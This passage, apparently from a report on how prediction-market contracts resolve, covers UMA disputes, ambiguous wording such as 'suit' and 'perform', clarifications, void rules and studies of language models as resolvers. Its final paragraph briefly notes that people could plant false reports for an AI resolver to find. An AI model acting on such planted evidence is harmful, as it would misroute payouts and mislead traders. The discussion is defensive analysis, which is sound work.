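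4. Voters can choose YES, NO or 50-50. They can also decide that it is too early to answer, which keeps the contract open.

Few disputes reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket contracts through November 2025. Resets had started 1,477 new rounds, and traders challenged the proposed outcome in only 253 of them. After a second challenge, settlement typically took another three to four days.

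The $5 reward encourages caution. A proposer with no position in the contract gains $5 if the proposal stands and loses $750 if it fails, so proposing is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 5/755, or about 0.7%. A large position changes these incentives. Suppose Ben holds 20,000 NO contracts that ought to be worthless. If he proposes NO and nobody challenges him, he collects $20,000. The attempt is profitable on average if the chance that nobody challenges him is above 750/20,750, or about 3.6%.

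A holder of YES would normally notice a false proposal, but the system relies on someone being available to dispute it, according to Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, which explains how a baseball contract came to resolve wrongly. Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* adds that nobody can challenge a proposal once the two hours pass. A missed dispute is the typical failure in a small market, and many AI contracts have few traders watching them.

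Restricting who may propose reduces this risk. The newer version of UMA's system can limit proposals to approved accounts, as it does on the AGI contract. In November 2025, one account made 45% of the proposals in this version, and five accounts made 71%. Nechepurenko found that, among settled contracts, 99.9% of first proposals matched the eventual outcome. But most of these outcomes were probably obvious, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy in hard cases.

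Voters face a different problem because they earn rewards for siding with the majority and can lose tokens for opposing it. A voter who believes that the rules favor YES but sees an 80% chance that most votes will go to NO can expect to do better by voting NO. This usually does no harm, because the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. But when a word is ambiguous, voters may find it easiest to agree on whatever the largest token holders prefer. Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and that the top 13 had enough to pass any ruling.

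Craig, a reporter for the crypto news site DL News, quotes the usual defense that voters have a strong incentive to follow the rules for the long-term good of the system. A token should be worth more if it secures honest rulings. But that benefit is spread across all token holders, while a voter who also holds the disputed contract keeps the whole profit from a bad ruling. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* that almost 20% of those judging disputes have financial ties to the outcomes.

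There is no ordinary appeal after the vote. Polymarket's administrators can pause a contract, reset it or resolve it by hand, but Nechepurenko counted only 17 pauses or flags and 10 other administrative actions among all the contracts he studied. The remaining option is a lawsuit, and Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports on one filed by July 2026 that alleges the resolution process is open to manipulation.

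### Manifold and Metaculus: authors and administrators

On Manifold, the question's author declares the outcome, usually after traders have argued about it in the comments. Moderators can take over if the author disappears, and can reverse a resolution that plainly contradicts the rules. Authors care about their reputation, since traders avoid those who resolve unfairly, but they may also hold a position in their own market. Resolutions typically go wrong when the author applies an interpretation that traders couldn't have known. In the market on whether a publicly accessible model would win olympiad gold, for example, the author disallowed clever prompts, although his rules didn't mention them.

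At Metaculus, administrators resolve questions, and for some important ones they appoint a resolution council, a person or small group with the final say. The administrators have no money at stake in the answer. Forecasters can object in the comments, and administrators can correct a mistake months later by recalculating everyone's scores. An exchange can't easily correct its payouts once the winners have withdrawn their money. Metaculus is more likely to fail by giving no answer, as when it voided the question on the Loebner silver medal after forecasters had worked on it for years.

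### Zelenskyy's suit

In May 2025 Polymarket listed a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a dark tailored jacket, a shirt and matching or nearly matching trousers, without a tie. Traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The rules didn't define "suit" and relied on a consensus of credible reporting.

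Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results of three votes on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. In the disputes dated June 25 and June 30, more than 90% of the voting power backed the answer that he had not yet worn one. In the third, dated July 4, 93% went to NO and 5% to YES. The contract paid NO on July 8, after $242 million in trading.

Voters had good reason to join the expected majority, so the lopsided vote doesn't show that the word "suit" was clear. They also had a precedent from May, when UMA ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Traders alleged manipulation when the contract seemed headed for YES, and again when it resolved to NO. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied the allegations.

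The disputed word was "suit", and its closest equivalent in an AI contract is "AGI". Most people can name things that clearly aren't AGI, but they disagree about borderline cases. Traders in Polymarket's AGI contract would have the same argument if newspapers reported that OpenAI had announced AGI but token holders thought OpenAI's statement fell short.

### Cardi B's performance

Kalshi's contract on Cardi B's Super Bowl appearance failed because its rules did not define "perform" precisely enough. A spokesperson told CBS News that the rules were clear (*Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*), but they distinguished singing from dancing in the background and did not cover mouthing the words.

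Kalshi paid 26 cents for each YES contract, so one trader received $1,300 instead of the $5,000 that a YES ruling would have paid. The trader filed a complaint with the CFTC asking for the remaining $3,700. The total at stake is uncertain because, according to Front Office Sports, the $47 million traded on Kalshi covered everyone who might perform, and Kalshi would not say how much of it was on Cardi B.

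AI contracts contain many verbs like "perform", including "release", "launch" and "solve". Polymarket has already had a dispute over this kind of wording. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders bet more than $59 million on whether the company's American platform would go live before the end of 2025. When Polymarket opened it to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether that counted. The staged release of GPT-6 Astra could have caused the same disagreement.

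Adverbs and adjectives in the criteria can also cause disputes. In June 2026, a contract on peace with Iran, with $345 million at stake, was stuck because traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The Metaculus questions on general AI require a system to pass a Turing test "reliably", which is just as hard to judge from one good result.

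### Rules that change after trading opens

When traders notice a gap in the rules, the platform can publish a clarification. Polymarket posts these as "additional context" and promises that they won't change a question's basic intent. Anybody can attach a note to a contract on the blockchain, but only notes from the contract's creator carry authority.

Nechepurenko found that creators issued 1,549 clarifications on 1,350 of the 185,550 contracts, about one contract in 137. He then compared the timing of the clarifications with the steps of the resolution process. Some contracts went through more than one round, so the table has more entries than there were clarifications.

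| When the clarification came | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request for an outcome | 58 | 3.4% |
| After the request, before the first proposal | 1,426 | 83.3% |
| After the first proposal, before a challenge or the end of the challenge period | 17 | 1.0% |
| After a reset, before the next proposal | 99 | 5.8% |
| After that next proposal | 60 | 3.5% |
| After UMA's system had settled the request | 51 | 3.0% |

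The 83% may include clarifications posted after the result was known. Polymarket's software usually files the request for an outcome when it creates the contract, so this row covers nearly the whole period of trading, including any time between the event and the first proposed outcome. A clarification of "perform" posted an hour after the halftime show would fall in this row if nobody had yet proposed an outcome. Nechepurenko had no record of when the events happened, so his data can't show which clarifications were made with knowledge of the result. The 51 late entries don't prove that anybody changed a settled outcome, since timing alone doesn't show what a clarification did.

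A clarification's value to each side depends heavily on when it comes. Suppose traders were pricing the invented contract on whether the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard would show 85% by the end of September 2026. In May, they saw a 60% chance of such a score with any harness and a 20% chance with the minimal one, and thought a resolver was equally likely to accept either reading. YES would cost 40 cents. A clarification in May would move the price to 60 or 20 cents, so one side would gain 20 cents at the other's expense. Traders could then sell or buy more at a price that reflected the new rule.

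Now suppose the exchange waits until October. By then Astra has passed with one harness and failed with the other, and YES costs 50 cents because traders don't know which reading will prevail. Publishing the same sentence then would move the price to $1 or zero. It would in effect be a ruling, made without the evidence, hearing or vote that a formal dispute would bring.

A clarification repairs a contract if the wording allows both readings and nobody yet knows whom the choice will help, but it rewrites the contract if it contradicts wording that traders had relied on. In the Halden contract, saying whether the leaderboard's rounded figure counts would be a repair. Accepting a score from a company's blog would be a rewrite, even if most traders thought it sensible, because the rules name the leaderboard. Someone who bought NO because leaderboards are slow to update would lose a bet they had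 understood correctly.

Even a fair change to a contract's wording gives an advantage to anyone who hears about it early. An exchange can limit this by halting trading before it posts the clarification and by forbidding staff to trade. It can often avoid the problem by changing only new contracts. Kalshi added a general rule on deaths to its rulebook in March 2026, days after it halted a contract with about $21.7 million in trading. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes the rule, which allows a contract to settle at the last price before the death of the person it is about. The halted contract already had a similar clause.

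### Ways out of an ambiguous case

Suppose the Halden leaderboard's main table shows a model at 80%, while the model's own page shows 398 correct answers out of 500, or 79.6%. The wording of the rules favors YES, because it requires only that the leaderboard "shows" 80%. The apparent intent may favor NO, since 80% of 500 problems is 400. Anna bought 1,000 YES contracts at 20 cents each, for $200, and the last traded price was 60 cents.

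| How the exchange settles it | Anna receives | Anna's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of the rules: YES | $1,000 | +$800 |
| Evident intent: NO | $0 | −$200 |
| Void, with a refund | $200 | $0 |
| Void, split 50-50 | $500 | +$300 |
| Void, at the last price | $600 | +$400 |

If a contract is resolved by its exact wording, everyone can read the rule before they trade. But this also rewards people who search for loopholes, and a newcomer who trusted the title may feel cheated. Following the intent protects that newcomer, but somebody has to decide what the intent was, and the drafter may never have thought about the disputed detail, such as rounding. Intent often works well among friends or on Manifold, but an exchange should probably use it only to choose between readings that the wording allows.

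A refund seems the fairest way to void a contract, but resale makes it difficult. Say Anna paid 20 cents for a YES contract, Ben paid 80 cents for the matching NO contract, and Anna later sold her YES to Carla for 60 cents. Refunding Ben and Carla would take $1.40, but the exchange holds only $1. It would have to recover the 40 cents Anna made on the sale, and she may have withdrawn the money. Splitting the dollar between the YES and NO holders avoids this problem because their shares always add up to $1.

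An even split, however, gives a trader who paid 5 cents for YES on an unlikely milestone a reason to argue that a clear NO is ambiguous, because a void would bring a gain of 45 cents. Traders who expect this will pay more for YES long before the deadline. If *v* is the chance of a void, *q* the chance of YES when there is no void, and *s* the amount that a void pays to YES, the contract is worth

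(1 − *v*)*q* + *vs*.

With a 20% chance of a void, an even split changes the price as follows:

| Chance of YES if the contract isn't void | Price with an even split | Price with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 cents | 5 cents |
| 20% | 26 cents | 20 cents |
| 50% | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 90% | 82 cents | 90 cents |

A refund leaves the price at *q* because buyers get back what they paid, but an even split pulls every price towards 50 cents. This can be particularly misleading for AI milestones, because disputes are most likely when a model or an announcement nearly meets the threshold. If traders see a 10% chance of YES, a 30% chance of a 50-50 void and a 60% chance of NO, the contract is worth 25 cents, which a reader could easily mistake for a 25% chance of the milestone.

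Settling a voided contract at the last price causes little distortion when a void is unlikely, but when a void is almost certain, traders are mostly betting on what the last price will be. If a contract has a 90% chance of being voided and a 10% chance of resolving YES if it isn't, YES is worth 46 cents to a trader who expects the last price to be 50 cents, but only 10 cents to one who expects it to be 10. A few large trades could then set the payout for everyone. Using the price from just before the disputed event, as Kalshi's rule on deaths does, makes manipulation harder because traders don't know in advance which moment will matter. In some sports contracts, Kalshi instead reserves the right to set a "last fair price" itself, which prevents manipulation by traders but gives the exchange more discretion.

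### AI models as resolvers

A language model can read the rules, search for evidence and give an answer within minutes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether five models would reach the same decisions as UMA on 259 disputed Polymarket contracts. They asked each model three times, took the majority answer, and told it to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 contracts, or 89.6%. A version of GPT-4o had the lowest agreement, at 71.4%.

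The models were much worse at predicting disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four of them the rules of 549 disputed contracts and 549 undisputed ones, without the later evidence. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified only about a third of the disputed contracts. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events rather than wording. That conclusion is too strong, because Mahrous and Di Pietro found a link between wording and disputes in a far larger sample, and a model given a dozen examples could miss a weak link.

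The 89.6% is a rate of agreement with UMA, whose rulings can be wrong, so it doesn't show whether a model is more or less accurate than UMA's voters. A model that answered NO on Zelenskyy's suit matched the ruling, whether or not the ruling was right. Suppose UMA's votes were right 85% of the time and a model agreed with 90% of them. The model would be correct 75% of the time if all its disagreements were with correct votes, and 95% of the time if they were all with incorrect ones.

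Some of the agreement may come from information about the vote's outcome rather than from judgment. Only the prompt told the model to ignore later information, so it might have found a report of the ruling or been trained on one. Evidence from before the vote can also include traders' predictions of the result.

Kota tested models on more ordinary cases, 1,189 Kalshi questions that closed after the start of May 2025. Three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same search results and answered separately. When Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the group matched Kalshi's outcome 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model. A simple majority should have reached about 91% if their errors had been independent, but the models often made the same mistakes. On a question about cuts to Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes,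 all three worked out that the planned cuts would pass the threshold, then answered NO because none of the sources they were given confirmed that the bill had become law.

Agreement with Kalshi fell to 76.1% when the models debated, because some models switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others had stated confidently. Models can check each other's steps in arithmetic, but they can't calculate which reading of an ambiguous rule is right.

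Disagreement among the three models is still a useful warning. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When all three agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. Kota therefore suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people. However, even a 2% error rate would matter for unlikely milestones.

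Most AI contracts may belong in the group that people should settle. The vote was right on 58% of the 50 questions about companies and 60% of the ten on science and technology, though both samples are small. Always answering NO would have been right on 59% of the whole set. The models in both studies are old by late 2026, and newer ones, such as those Bosse and colleagues used, would probably search better and misread fewer dates. But even a stronger model can't find a definition that the drafter never wrote. Kota also used the platform's own decisions as the correct answers.

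### When a model judges its maker

An exchange that used a GPT model to decide whether OpenAI had announced AGI would create a conflict of interest, even if nobody at OpenAI tried to influence the result. The company chooses what the model learns about AGI and about OpenAI, and it can update the model while the contract is open. Its staff could also test draft announcements on the model to learn which phrases produce a YES. A rival's model would have a conflict of interest in the opposite direction. Every leading AI developer has an interest in the outcome of a contract on which company has the best model, so using a panel of models from several developers would reduce the bias without removing it.

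An exchange can measure some of this bias before trading opens. It could write 100 invented announcements, attribute each one first to OpenAI and then to a competitor, and compare the model's verdicts. If the model answered YES to 18 of the announcements when they came from OpenAI but to only 11 when they came from the competitor, the exchange should not use it for that contract. The exchange should also fix the version, prompt and search tools of whichever model it uses in the rules, so that an update can't change how the contract resolves.

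Publishing these details would let traders test the resolver on hypothetical cases, which they can't do with a committee, but it would also help anyone trying to fool it. Rahman and colleagues warn that people could plant false evidence for an AI resolver to find, and that errors could compound if AI systems write the news, trade on it and use it to settle contracts. A contract that relies on a consensus of credible reporting is especially vulnerable, because a false report of an AGI announcement could spread through dozens of automated news sites before the resolver ran its search. Human reviewers would catch some of these cases if they checked the company's original statement instead of just counting headlines.
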